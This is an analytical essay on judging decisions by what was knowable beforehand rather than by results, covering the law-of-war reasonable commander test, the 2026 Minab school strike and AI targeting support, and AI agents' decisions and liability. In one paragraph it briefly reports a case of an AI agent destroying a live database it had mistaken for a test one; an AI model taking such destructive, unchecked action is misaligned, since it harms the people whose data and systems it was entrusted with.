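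A result can be good evidence about a decision, provided the judge knows what results a lawful decision would have produced. To know that, the judge needs an error rate, a list of the possible targets and some account of innocent explanations, such as a faulty gun. The trial judges guessed the error rate, then used that guess to interpret the orders.

On one point the majority themselves seem to have judged by results. The army had fired twelve shells at an apartment block where it believed the Serb leader Milan Martić was, and the trial judges had held that the risk to his neighbours was excessive. The majority discounted that finding partly because the trial judges had made no findings about actual damage or casualties. Agius replied that the trial judges did not need to make them. The treaty's wording supports him, because the question is what harm the army should have expected when it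 fired.

### A state's breach and a person's guilt

The law of war binds states as well as individuals, and a court can find that a state has broken a rule without convicting anyone. Hayashi's article for the Lieber Institute summarises an account of the law by Yasmin Naqvi, a contributor to *Honest Errors?*. On her account, there is no violation if a commander acted reasonably on the information available at the time, even if the commander was wrong about the facts. The commander has also committed no crime if the mistake rules out the state of mind that the crime requires.

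The difficult case is the commander who sincerely but carelessly trusts last year's report about the warehouse. The state has probably failed to take feasible precautions. Whether the commander is a criminal depends on the court. The Galić judges held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence was not. An attacker is reckless if he accepts the possibility of hitting civilians without being certain of it. Nasu objects that any commander who attacks a lawful target near civilians accepts some risk to them, and that the law permits this if the expected harm is not excessive. He adds that the drafters of the Rome Statute deliberately left recklessness out of its general requirement for guilt.

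Article 32 of the Rome Statute says that a mistake of fact excuses a defendant only if it negates the mental element of the crime, which is usually intent and knowledge. It does not say that the mistake has to be reasonable. According to Piątkowski, most authors think an honest mistake is enough, and an English court held the same in Morgan. He found no defendant who had relied on this defence before an international criminal court by 2013, so the judges had not had to decide whether the mistake must be reasonable.

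Naqvi would have the International Criminal Court accept only reasonable mistakes, partly to exclude wilful blindness, which means avoiding the truth in order to deny knowing it. This would protect civilians better, but it is hard to reconcile with the text of the rule, which requires knowledge. A commander who carelessly mistakes a shelter for a depot does not know that the people inside are civilians, so a conviction would punish carelessness. A court can often deal with wilful blindness under the honesty requirement instead. A commander who suspects that families are in the warehouse, and refuses to look at the photograph for that reason, hardly has an honest belief that the warehouse holds only rockets.

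A claim against a state is different, because nobody goes to prison. In 2022 a civil court in The Hague held that the Dutch bombing of a walled compound near Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007 was unlawful, because there had been too little data for a reasonable commander to classify the compound as a military target. Nasu cites this ruling as an example of courts inferring violations from outside evidence, and complains that it obliges governments to produce their operational records. But by his own account the court asked what data the commander had, which is the right question under the ex ante standard. It also seems fair to ask the government for the records, since the victims have no way of getting them.

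### Deference, vagueness and institutional error

One objection is that the test defers too much to soldiers. The commander being judged often controls the evidence about the decision, and the standard is what another commander would consider reasonable. Stephen Townley observes that outsiders often lack access to targeting data, so they judge attacks by their effects. If they refuse to do that, they may be unable to judge at all.

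Nasu proposes looking for patterns. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on claims from the war between those countries, looked for frequent or pervasive misconduct and disregarded isolated incidents. It held that civilian casualties alone did not prove a violation. Nasu thinks that repeated failures to send reconnaissance, or repeated choices of an unsuitable weapon or time of day, can show that an army is not taking care. This works well for a long campaign, in which bad luck is unlikely to explain everything, but it offers little to the victims of a single careless attack, which may look like an isolated incident.

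The reasonable commander is also poorly defined. Valentin Jeutner, whose argument Hayashi summarises for the Lieber Institute, compares the test with the reasonable person in English and American private law. He sees both as ways to make people view their conduct from somebody else's position, and asks whose position that should be. The imaginary commander could be a soldier or an ordinary person, and could care equally about all civilians or put those of their own country first. Jeutner also cites research suggesting that power reduces empathy, in which case commanders may be badly placed to imagine how an attack looks to the people under it.

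Henderson and Reece accept that the treaties leave the key terms undefined, and do not regard comparing harm with advantage as mechanical. Their reasonable commander has military training and experience, and they call the standard "objective but qualified". Gillard similarly describes "excessive" as "a wide but not indeterminate standard".

These replies work better for questions of fact than for questions of value. A trained officer can judge whether the reports justified the belief that a warehouse held rockets, and other trained officers can check the answer. Military experience also helps to estimate the advantage of destroying the rockets, but it gives soldiers no special authority on how many civilian deaths that advantage is worth. Two commanders could agree on every fact and still answer that question differently, and the test sets no limit on how far apart their answers can be before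 one of them is unreasonable.

The last objection concerns errors that institutions produce. In May 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. According to Piątkowski, the planners meant to attack a Yugoslav military supply office, but their intelligence gave the wrong location. He distinguishes this from an accident, in which a weapon misses a correctly chosen target. The bombs hit the building the planners selected, and the crews had little reason to doubt the choice.

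Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale, as summarised by Hayashi, point out that armies both distribute information among their members and withhold it. A drone operator cannot realistically bypass several superiors to check a target. The operator's belief may seem reasonable only because others have filtered the evidence, and Talbert and Wolfendale think that whether it is reasonable may depend on how people higher up reached their judgments. They also worry that armies which describe civilian deaths as "tragic mistakes" come to assume that nobody is to blame for them.

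A court can partly answer this by applying the test to more people. Article 57 covers those who plan attacks as well as those who carry them out, so judges can ask whether a competent analyst would have checked the address. But an organisation can fail even when each of its members behaves reasonably. Suppose one office holds the right address, another holds the wrong one, and neither has reason to consult the other. No individual has been careless, but the state may have been, depending on whether a judge treats everything in its files as information that was available to it.

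## What information counts as available

Under the ex ante standard, the verdict on a strike at a wrong address can depend on whether the right address, filed in another office, counts as available information. There are at least four ways to read "available":

- Known: what the decision-maker had in mind.
- Given: everything known, plus whatever someone had sent or shown to the decision-maker, even if it went unread.
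- Obtainable: everything given, plus whatever the decision-maker could have found out in time.
- Held: everything obtainable, plus whatever the organisation had somewhere in its files or in its employees' heads.

Suppose an engineer migrates a database without making a backup. The migration tool usually fails once in 1,000 runs, and at that rate skipping the backup would be the better choice. But the tool fails once in 100 runs on this type of database, which makes skipping the backup a bad choice. The table shows how the verdict on the engineer depends on where the 1-in-100 figure was.

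| Where the figure was | Known | Given | Obtainable | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the engineer's memory | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| In an unread email to the engineer | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| On the tool maker's public website | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| In another department's closed records | Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Nowhere, because nobody had measured it | Good | Good | Good | Good |

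If a judge counts only what the engineer knew, people benefit from leaving their email unread. The tribunal that acquitted Lothar Rendulic avoided this problem by holding that army commanders could not ordinarily deny knowledge of reports that had reached their headquarters. But counting everything the company held would fault the engineer for records the engineer could not open. That standard is a much fairer test of the company, which could have opened those records because it decides which departments see each other's.

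When judging one person's decision, it is usually best to count information as available if the person could have obtained it. The British declaration on the First Additional Protocol comes close to this reading by referring to information that is "reasonably available". But a patient person can find out almost anything, so this reading needs a limit.

### When to check

A decision-maker should check before acting if:

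chance of error × chance that the check finds it × harm avoided > cost of delay

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 5% chance that a record is wrong. Acting on a wrong record would do 1,000 units of harm. A check would find the error four times out of five, but the delay would do 10 units of harm. The check would prevent an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 units of harm, four times the harm from the delay. It would therefore reduce the total expected harm from 50 units to 20, with 10 from errors it misses and 10 from the delay.

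The planner can use the same calculation to decide when to stop checking. If the first check finds nothing, the chance that the record is wrong falls from 5% to about 1% (0.01 ÷ 0.96). A second, independent check of the same quality would be worth about 8 units, less than the loss from the delay. The planner can therefore go ahead, and it is bad luck if the record still turns out to be wrong.

This works only if the second check is independent of the first. Three people who look at the same old photograph have made little more than one check, because they will all miss anything that has changed since it was taken.

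Checks can also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly rejects 2% of correct records, and each false alarm wastes 200 units, then false alarms waste 0.95 × 0.02 × 200 = 3.8 units per check on average, and the check is still well worth making.

The planner can apply the rule with a rough estimate of the chance of error, before finding out whether there is one. With the original figures, the check is worth making whenever that chance is above 1.25%. The age of a record is a good clue and takes almost no effort to look up. If 1% of the buildings on a target list change their use each year, a seven-year-old entry has about a 7% chance of being out of date.

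An organisation can apply the rule to its own files. Suppose that linking two databases would cost 20,000 units and give planners a check worth 40 units in each of 1,000 decisions, or 40,000 units in total. If the organisation never builds the link, that is the bad decision, even if every planner later does as well as possible with an incomplete file.

Harm is the hardest quantity to agree on. In war, delay hurts the attacking army, but a mistake mostly harms other people, so a planner who counts only his own side's losses will check too little before attacking.

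### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. AP (2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war and said that at least one American missile had hit the school.

Counts of the dead differ. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives two figures: 157, including 123 children, from independent investigators, and 156 from the local prosecutor. Iranian state media gave a higher figure, which news organisations report differently. It is 168 people in Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), but 168 children and 14 adults in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, a CNN report from July.

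The facts about the school building are the best established because anyone can check them. It was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound and stood less than 100 yards from a naval base the Guards still used. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall was built between the school and the compound sometime from 2013 to 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the school's separate entrances to early 2016 at the latest and identified a play area in Google Earth imagery from 2017. The school also had its own website and, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), appeared in Iranian business listings.

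The United States was almost certainly responsible for the strike, but accounts conflict on whether it has admitted this. On 7 March, President Trump told reporters that the strike was "done by Iran", according to ProPublica. The law professor Gabor Rona (2026) wrote in *The Iranian School Strike* that month that the Pentagon had conceded responsibility. Shalev quotes a partial admission from Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who said on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July, AP reported that the Trump administration had yet to accept the blame directly.

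### What unnamed officials have said

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous sources. In a New York Times report that Futurism summarises, they said that officers at Central Command, which ran the war, had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry. The Decoder also cites the New York Times as reporting that the images in use were seven years old.

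A Bloomberg investigation in September described the same note. According to a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in the internal inquiry. The two reports may come from the same few people, so they hardly count as independent confirmation.

More seriously, Cohen's sources alleged that the databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. In Albergotti's account, by contrast, reviewers who had not compared new images with old ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

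It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign.

### The four readings at Minab

The relevant information was in several different places, and the evidence for some of it is much better than for the rest.

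| Information | Where it was | Evidence | Reading needed to count it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database listed the site as military | Target database | Unnamed officials | Known |
| Target data for Iran was badly out of date | Warnings in the databases | Unnamed sources; another account conflicts | Given |
| There was a school on the site | Satellite images and the school's website | Public | Obtainable |
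| An analyst had noticed the changes | A tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed officials | Held |

If only known information counts, the commanders' decision was probably acceptable, since none of these accounts includes a claim that they knew about the school. If given information counts, the verdict depends on whether Cohen or Albergotti is right about the warnings. If obtainable information counts, the decision looks bad on public evidence alone.

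Time pressure is a weak excuse here. According to Erfan, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Searching for ten minutes on each would take about 167 hours, which 21 people could finish in an eight-hour day. Suppose, using invented figures, that one record in 100 contained a mistake like this one, that a search would reveal nine out of ten of them, and that each mistake would kill 150 people. Each search would then save an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × 150 = 1.35 lives. Even if the mistakes were a hundred times rarer, about twelve hours of searching would save a life. Albergotti's sources also said that the military would have selected the compound well in advance, unlike a moving target that might escape.

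Staff cuts complicate the reading of "available" as "obtainable". Kalinin (2026), in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, relays Bloomberg's report that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team checked the Minab site. Planners with fewer colleagues can find out less in the time they have. An organisation that dismisses its checkers could then defend each later decision by pointing out how little its planners could have learned. To prevent this, anyone judging those decisions has to examine the decision to cut staff too.

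The 2019 note counts as available only if the judge is assessing the United States as a whole, because a planner without access to the analyst's tool could not have read it. But the Pentagon controlled both systems and had plenty of notice of problems with its target records. According to The Decoder, the official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government, had reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The database's replacement is years behind schedule.

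### Recklessness or negligence

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the United States had attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", which the mission said went beyond negligence.

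Reuters first reported that the United States had acted on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site, but later withdrew the claim. The corrected story, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026), refers instead to the nearby naval complex.

The satellite images and the website are good evidence of negligence because they prove that the truth was easy to find, but they do not prove recklessness, which depends on what somebody knew about the risk.

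*Minab Revisited* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, summarises the lawyer Joseph Orenstein as concluding that the strike clearly violated the law of war, but that negligence would not make it a war crime. Recklessness could be enough under the Galić judgment. The families need help just as much whether the strike was negligent or reckless, and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states compensate victims of war without anyone having to prove a crime.

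Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) criticises the mission for saying too little to make its case convincing. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) also faults the mission's analysis, although it takes as certain that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes during the conflict. The mission acknowledged that it had no replies from the United States and no full account of the Pentagon's findings.

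Rona's criticism seems fair. The strongest public evidence that commanders knew of a risk is Cohen's report about the warnings, which relies on unnamed sources. Even if it is accurate, commanders may have known only that many of their records were old, not that this building was likely to be civilian.

It is hard to decide how much that general knowledge should count. Suppose a commander approves 1,000 targets, each with a 1% chance of being a civilian building. The commander should expect to hit about ten civilian buildings. A judge who examines one strike at a time may not see a "substantial" risk, even though approving the whole list makes it nearly certain that civilians will be killed by mistake. If the warnings existed, it makes more sense to judge the approval of the whole list, because the commanders bypassed the warnings for the list as a whole.

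### The Pentagon's inquiry

The Pentagon's own inquiry could settle much of this. Reuters (2026) reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had put a general from outside Central Command in charge of it. Cohen reports that the general's findings reached Central Command in April and have stayed there. An unnamed official explained that the failures went back years and needed more examination. According to Erfan, officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months, but a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

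Cohen's sources also said that nobody had ordered the standard review in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the relevant images and intelligence after a notable strike. Such a review would help establish what information could have been obtained before the strike. One source said it could have run alongside the inquiry, while an American official said the inquiry was meant to replace it.

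According to the same sources, Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the interviews from the inquiry, although commanders still ordering strikes could have learned from them. If that is right, the military again had information that the people choosing targets did not have.

### Relying on a machine's recommendation

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, helps the American military analyse targets and plan attacks. It combines data from more than 150 sources, according to Kalinin, and includes Anthropic's model Claude (Defense One, 2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials for the claim that the Pentagon used Maven to identify its top-priority targets in Iran.

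There are conflicting accounts of Maven's role at Minab. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that doesn't show that the school was one of them. Albergotti's sources blamed people and thought the compound had probably been on a target list for years. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that officials who spoke to the New York Times also considered AI an unlikely cause.

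Bloomberg's sources described a more indirect role. They said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but that it had not done so for Minab. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence showed its software had caused the strike. Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon "blames AI", goes well beyond these accounts.

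Expecting a machine to catch a mistake can be a form of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than its record justifies. People show it when they follow a system's bad advice or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm.

The checking rule shows how much a missing alarm can matter. Suppose again that 5% of records are wrong. If a system flags four out of five wrong records, a record without a flag has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If the system doesn't check for outdated records, the chance is still 5%. A commander who wrongly assumes that the system makes this check will underestimate the chance of error about fivefold. The system's agreement with the commander is equally uninformative if both have relied on the same outdated entry.

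The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argues that AI decision-support systems weaken the human judgment on which the reasonable commander test depends. These systems can produce recommendations faster than people can examine them, so a commander may approve judgments that nobody has really made. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, gave Albergotti a similar warning about "short-circuiting critical human review".

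Dorsey's concern also exposes a weakness in the test. If all commanders come to trust the same system, trusting it will look competent. A judge would do better to ask what evidence the commanders had that the system was trustworthy.

One reply is that people make these mistakes too, and that AI might have prevented this one. Albergotti points out that software can take in far more information than human analysts, and that a simple internet search could have saved the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. According to Erfan, Palantir added functions to Maven after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed.

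This is a good argument for building such checks, but a commander could not rely on a function that Maven did not yet have. Skill at one task also does not show that a system is good at another. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures are old, and they do not measure how well Maven could tell whether a database entry was out of date.

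Field results are also hard to interpret. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's summary of his article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), reports that the monitoring group Airwars counted 64 alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Most of that increase came from the larger number of strikes, since deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, so the figures cannot isolate Maven's effect.

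A commander can reasonably rely on a recommendation if there is good evidence that the system is accurate at the task in question and the remaining risk is too small to justify another check. That depends on knowing what the system has and has not examined. Nobody can judge whether a commander was right to trust the system without a record that it was used. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the American military said it had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular strikes.

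### What an AI agent can be said to know

An AI agent that makes its own decisions raises the same problem, because its information is also spread over several places: its training, the text it is working from, files it could open, and people it could ask. These correspond roughly to the four readings.

Information from training is the hardest to classify. The text used to train an agent's language model may include a page about a migration tool that fails once in 100 runs with a certain type of database. The agent may still not recall that page when it matters, just as an engineer may not recall a manual they read years ago. Training also stops at some date, so the agent cannot have learned from it about faults discovered later.

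Unlike a person, an agent can be copied, so a reviewer can test what it knew by giving 20 fresh copies the same text it had and asking each to list the risks of the migration. If 18 of them mention the failure rate, it is reasonable to say the agent knew it. If they mention it only when the reviewer asks about that exact fault, the agent probably had the fact stored but had no cue to use it. The general question is the fairer test, because only someone who knows how the migration ended would think to ask the specific one.

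Everything in the text an agent works from counts as available, including its instructions, the user's messages and the results of its earlier actions. An agent has less excuse than a person for ignoring a warning in that text, because it processes the text every time it acts, but it can still give the warning too little weight when the text is hundreds of pages long.

During long jobs, some agents replace earlier text with a summary to save space. If the summary leaves out the user's warning about the database, the agent no longer has it. The user can fairly complain, since they did give the warning, but the fault may lie with whoever designed the summaries rather than with the agent's final decision.

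Files the agent could have opened are obtainable, and the checking rule determines which of them it should have read. Suppose the agent assumes a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, with a 5% chance that the true rate is 1 in 100. If it knew the rate was 1 in 100, it would make a backup, which at that rate is worth 41 units more than going ahead without one. If a log file has an 80% chance of revealing the higher rate when that is the true rate, reading it is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 41 = 1.64 units. An agent that can read the file in a second loses perhaps 0.1 units by doing so, much less than the expected gain, so it should read the file.

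Asking a person takes longer. If the owner needs an hour to reply and the delay does 10 units of harm, the agent should not ask about the failure rate. But suppose the agent is about to delete what it takes to be a test database, and there is a 5% chance that the database is live and that deleting it would do 5,000 units of harm. A question that would reveal the mistake four times out of five would prevent an expected 200 units of harm, so the agent should ask and wait for an answer. In the case Antipov reported, an agent destroyed a live database that it had mistaken for a test one, and such a question might have prevented the loss.

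A reviewer can expect an agent to find more than a person would, because it can search thousands of files in the time a person needs to read one. But the reviewer should count only the files the agent had permission to open. Breaking into a colleague's account to check a failure rate would have been worse than skipping the backup, even though the agent would have found the correct rate. If the agent had reason to think the answer was in a file it could not open, it could have asked for access.

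The held reading matters most when a company runs many copies of the same agent. Suppose one copy discovers on Monday that the migration tool fails once in 100 runs, and records this in a log that no other copy can read. On Tuesday a second copy uses the tool without making a backup and destroys a database. The company held the failure rate much as the Pentagon held the analyst's note. The second copy may have made a good decision given what it could find out, but the company made a bad one if it could easily have shared the log.

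## When outcomes should count

Even if the second copy decided well, it still destroyed someone's database. The four main arguments for giving such results some weight concern blame, evidence, incentives and compensation. Only the argument from evidence bears directly on whether a decision was good.

### Moral luck

Two drivers forget to have their brakes checked, and both cars' brakes fail. One car rolls to a stop on an empty road, and the other hits a child. Most people blame the driver who hit the child more, although the two were equally careless.

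The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in the 1970s under the name of moral luck. The argument for letting the result affect blame has three premises:

1. The two drivers were equally careless.
2. They differ only in whether a child was in the road, which neither of them controlled.
3. The driver who hit the child deserves more blame.

If all three are true, the blame a person deserves can depend on luck. That contradicts what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle. The principle is that we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on things under their control, so two people who differ only in their luck deserve the same judgment.

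Defenders of the principle usually deny the third premise and look for another reason why it seems true. One suggestion is that people rarely know exactly how careless someone was, so they treat harm as a sign of carelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Kneer and Machery that fit this explanation. Participants who compared two stories with different endings tended to blame both characters equally. Participants who read only one story gave more blame when it ended in harm, almost entirely because they thought the character had been more negligent.

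Another suggestion is that outcomes should change only how people feel. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander will not, and he may want to make amends. Susan Wolf thinks it is a virtue to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions in this way, even beyond what justice requires. On this view, the careless driver who hit a child should feel worse than the careless driver who didn't, but nobody should judge him more harshly.

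Domsky objects that people do judge the driver more harshly, and don't merely expect him to feel worse. Moore argues that if the driver is right to blame himself more, we have no good reason left to deny moral luck. A possible answer to Moore is that Williams's lorry driver has good reason to feel terrible even though he did nothing wrong, so a feeling like his can be appropriate without being a kind of blame.

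If the Control Principle rules out blame for anything that depends on luck, there may be nothing left to blame anyone for. Nagel pointed out that luck affects people's circumstances and characters as well as the results of their actions. Some Germans who collaborated with the Nazis, for example, might have led blameless lives if their employers had moved them to Argentina in 1929. Hartman, in *In Defense of Moral Luck*, accepts instead that luck in results, circumstances and character can partly determine how blameworthy someone is.

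Michael Zimmerman offers a compromise by separating the scope of responsibility from its degree. If two drivers are equally careless but only one hits a child, in his view that driver is responsible for more, because he caused an injury, but he is no more blameworthy than the other.

Judging the decision itself does not require settling this dispute. The argument for moral luck starts from the premise that both drivers were equally careless, so it cannot show that the result made one driver's decision worse. Even if Hartman is right, luck affects only how much blame the driver deserves.

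### What one failure shows

A result can still help a reviewer find out how careful someone was. Suppose that 20% of AI agents are careless and fail once in 100 tasks, while the rest are careful and fail once in 1,000. If these agents carry out 100,000 tasks, one fifth of them by careless agents, the expected failures are:

- Careless agents: 20,000 × 0.01 = 200
- Careful agents: 80,000 × 0.001 = 80

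Careless agents therefore caused 200 of the 280 failures. If a reviewer knows only that an agent has failed once, the probability that it is careless rises from 20% to about 71%. A success barely changes that probability, because both kinds of agent nearly always succeed.

| Agent's record | Probability that it is careless |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One success | 19.9% |
| 100 successes | 9% |
| One failure | 71% |
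| One failure in 100 tasks | 51% |
| One failure in 1,000 tasks | 0.03% |
| Two failures in two tasks | 96% |

It takes about 254 successes to cancel out one failure. But most agents that have been in use for a long time have hundreds of successes, and a reviewer who opens a file only when something goes wrong can easily forget to count them. An agent with one failure in 1,000 tasks is almost certainly careful.

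The inference also needs failure rates from outside the case being judged, which the trial judges in Gotovina's case did not have. Even a sound inference is often wrong about individuals. A company that replaced any agent that failed one task would replace 80 careful agents for every 200 careless ones.

How much we can learn from a result also depends on the activity. In *The fair reward problem*, Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019) consider it adequate to reward success where skill largely determines it, as in chess, but not where luck does, as in roulette.

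### Counting the same failure twice

The outcome is most useful to a reviewer who cannot see how the decision was made. Courts have a doctrine for this situation, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). According to *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016), a court applying it presumes negligence from the injury when it has no evidence of how the defendant behaved.

If the log shows that the agent knew the risk was 1 in 100 and skipped the backup anyway, the decision was bad whether or not the database was lost. If the log shows that the agent checked everything it reasonably could, losing the database doesn't make those checks less thorough. In either case, judging the decision more harshly because of the loss would be outcome bias.

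Double counting can be harder to spot when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose a reviewer raises the probability of carelessness to 71% because the agent failed. The reviewer then infers that the risk must have been obvious, since the database was destroyed, and counts this as further evidence of carelessness. The reviewer has now multiplied the odds by ten twice for the same failure, reaching 96%, which is the correct figure for an agent that has failed two tasks out of two.

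In *Moral hazard and observability*, the economist Bengt Holmstrom (1979) modeled an employer who sets a worker's pay by the result of the work. He proved that further information can improve the contract if, and only if, it reveals something about what the worker did that the result does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle. One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose machine breaks down. Knowing which part failed helps, because he can look after only some of the parts, and he should earn more if the part that failed was outside his control.

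The principle can also show that a striking fact is irrelevant. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), considers a homeowner whose precautions make a burglary less likely but do not affect how much a burglar takes. The value of the stolen goods adds nothing to what the burglary itself reveals about the precautions, so the insurer should charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss. Likewise, if every database has the same backup policy, losing a valuable one is no stronger evidence of carelessness than losing a less valuable one.

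### Paying for results when care is hidden

Holmstrom's main argument for counting results is about incentives. It has four premises:

1. The employer can see the result of the work but not how much care the worker took.
2. Care costs the worker something, such as time or effort.
3. The result depends partly on chance.
4. The worker dislikes risk.

Under these conditions, the best contract makes pay depend on the result, even though the worker will sometimes lose money through bad luck. If the employer could see how careful the worker was, it would be better to require care and spare the worker that risk.

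Suppose a contractor can reduce the chance of a failed migration from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 by doing 10 units' worth of extra work. The client wants to set a penalty for failure just large enough to make the extra work worthwhile. If the client sees only results, the extra work reduces the chance of a penalty by 0.009, so the penalty has to be at least 10 ÷ 0.009, or about 1,111 units. If the client can also read logs that reliably show whether the contractor did the extra work, the client has other options.

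| What the client checks | Penalty needed | Average penalty per careful job | Logs read per 1,000 careful jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | 1,111 | 1.11 | 0 |
| The log after each failure | 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| One log in ten, at random | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Every log | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

A client who looks only at results will penalise a careful contractor about once in 1,000 jobs. The client can avoid this, and still make it worthwhile for the contractor to be careful, by reading one log after each failure. In this example, a bad result is best used as a reason to investigate. Holmstrom notes that investigating only after bad results is common, and that random checks can also work well.

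Holmström points out in his lecture that, oddly, an employer who pays for results sets pay as if using the result to work out whether the worker made an effort. In the model, the employer already knows that he did, because the contract made the effort worthwhile. An unlucky worker therefore loses money even though the employer is sure he did his job. The penalty is there to give him a reason to take care, not to judge his decision.

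The main practical objection is that people paid for measurable results tend to neglect everything else. Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, an American bank that heavily pressured its branch managers to meet sales targets. Some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it had to pay $185 million in penalties. He also thinks BP's push for more aggressive oil exploration probably contributed to its spill in the Gulf of Mexico, since safety is harder to measure than successful drilling. Under such pressure, delaying repairs to a backup system may seem to carry almost no risk.

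Holmström often recommends weakening the reward for whatever is easy to measure. Firms can also assign tasks differently or set rules. Most employees receive fixed pay.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, people who injure others pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, argues that this rule gives them a reason to be careful but no reason to do less of a risky activity. A careful driver who won't have to pay for accidents may drive on a whim, although every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, the driver pays for the harm even when careful, and so will go out only if the trip is worth more than the expected cost of accidents.

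Suppose a careful AI agent destroys a stranger's data once in 1,000 runs, and each loss does 5,000 units of harm. The expected harm is then 5 units per run. If a run is worth 3 units to the operator, a negligence rule lets the operator go ahead without paying for the harm, which leaves everyone together 2 units worse off on average. Strict liability makes the operator pay for the harm, so the same run becomes unprofitable. A run worth 8 units would go ahead under either rule, and it should, because its value exceeds the expected harm.

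This argument is about harm to strangers. Shavell finds that a negligence rule also works well when the victims are customers who correctly judge the risk, because they count the risk as part of the price. If customers underestimate the risk, they buy too much.

Shavell also assumes that nobody minds risk and that the legal system costs nothing to run. In his simplest case, victims can do nothing to prevent the accident. When they can, strict liability also has a flaw, because pedestrians who know that drivers will pay have no reason to walk less. He proves that no rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives. The choice of rule then depends on whose activity is more important to limit.

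Courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. If he is right, companies that run AI agents should not be exempt from strict liability just because the agents are becoming common.

### Which premises fit an AI agent

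Most of these incentive arguments fit the companies behind an AI agent better than they fit the agent.

| Premise | AI agent | Developer or operator |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot see how much care it took | Often false, if someone keeps good logs | Often true of testing and supervision |
| Care is costly to it | Only if its reward penalises delay or extra steps | True |
| It dislikes risk | False if it simply maximises expected reward | True of many companies |
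| The prospect of paying damages makes it more careful | False, as it has no money of its own | True if it can pay and expects a claim |
| It decides how often the activity takes place | Rarely true | True |

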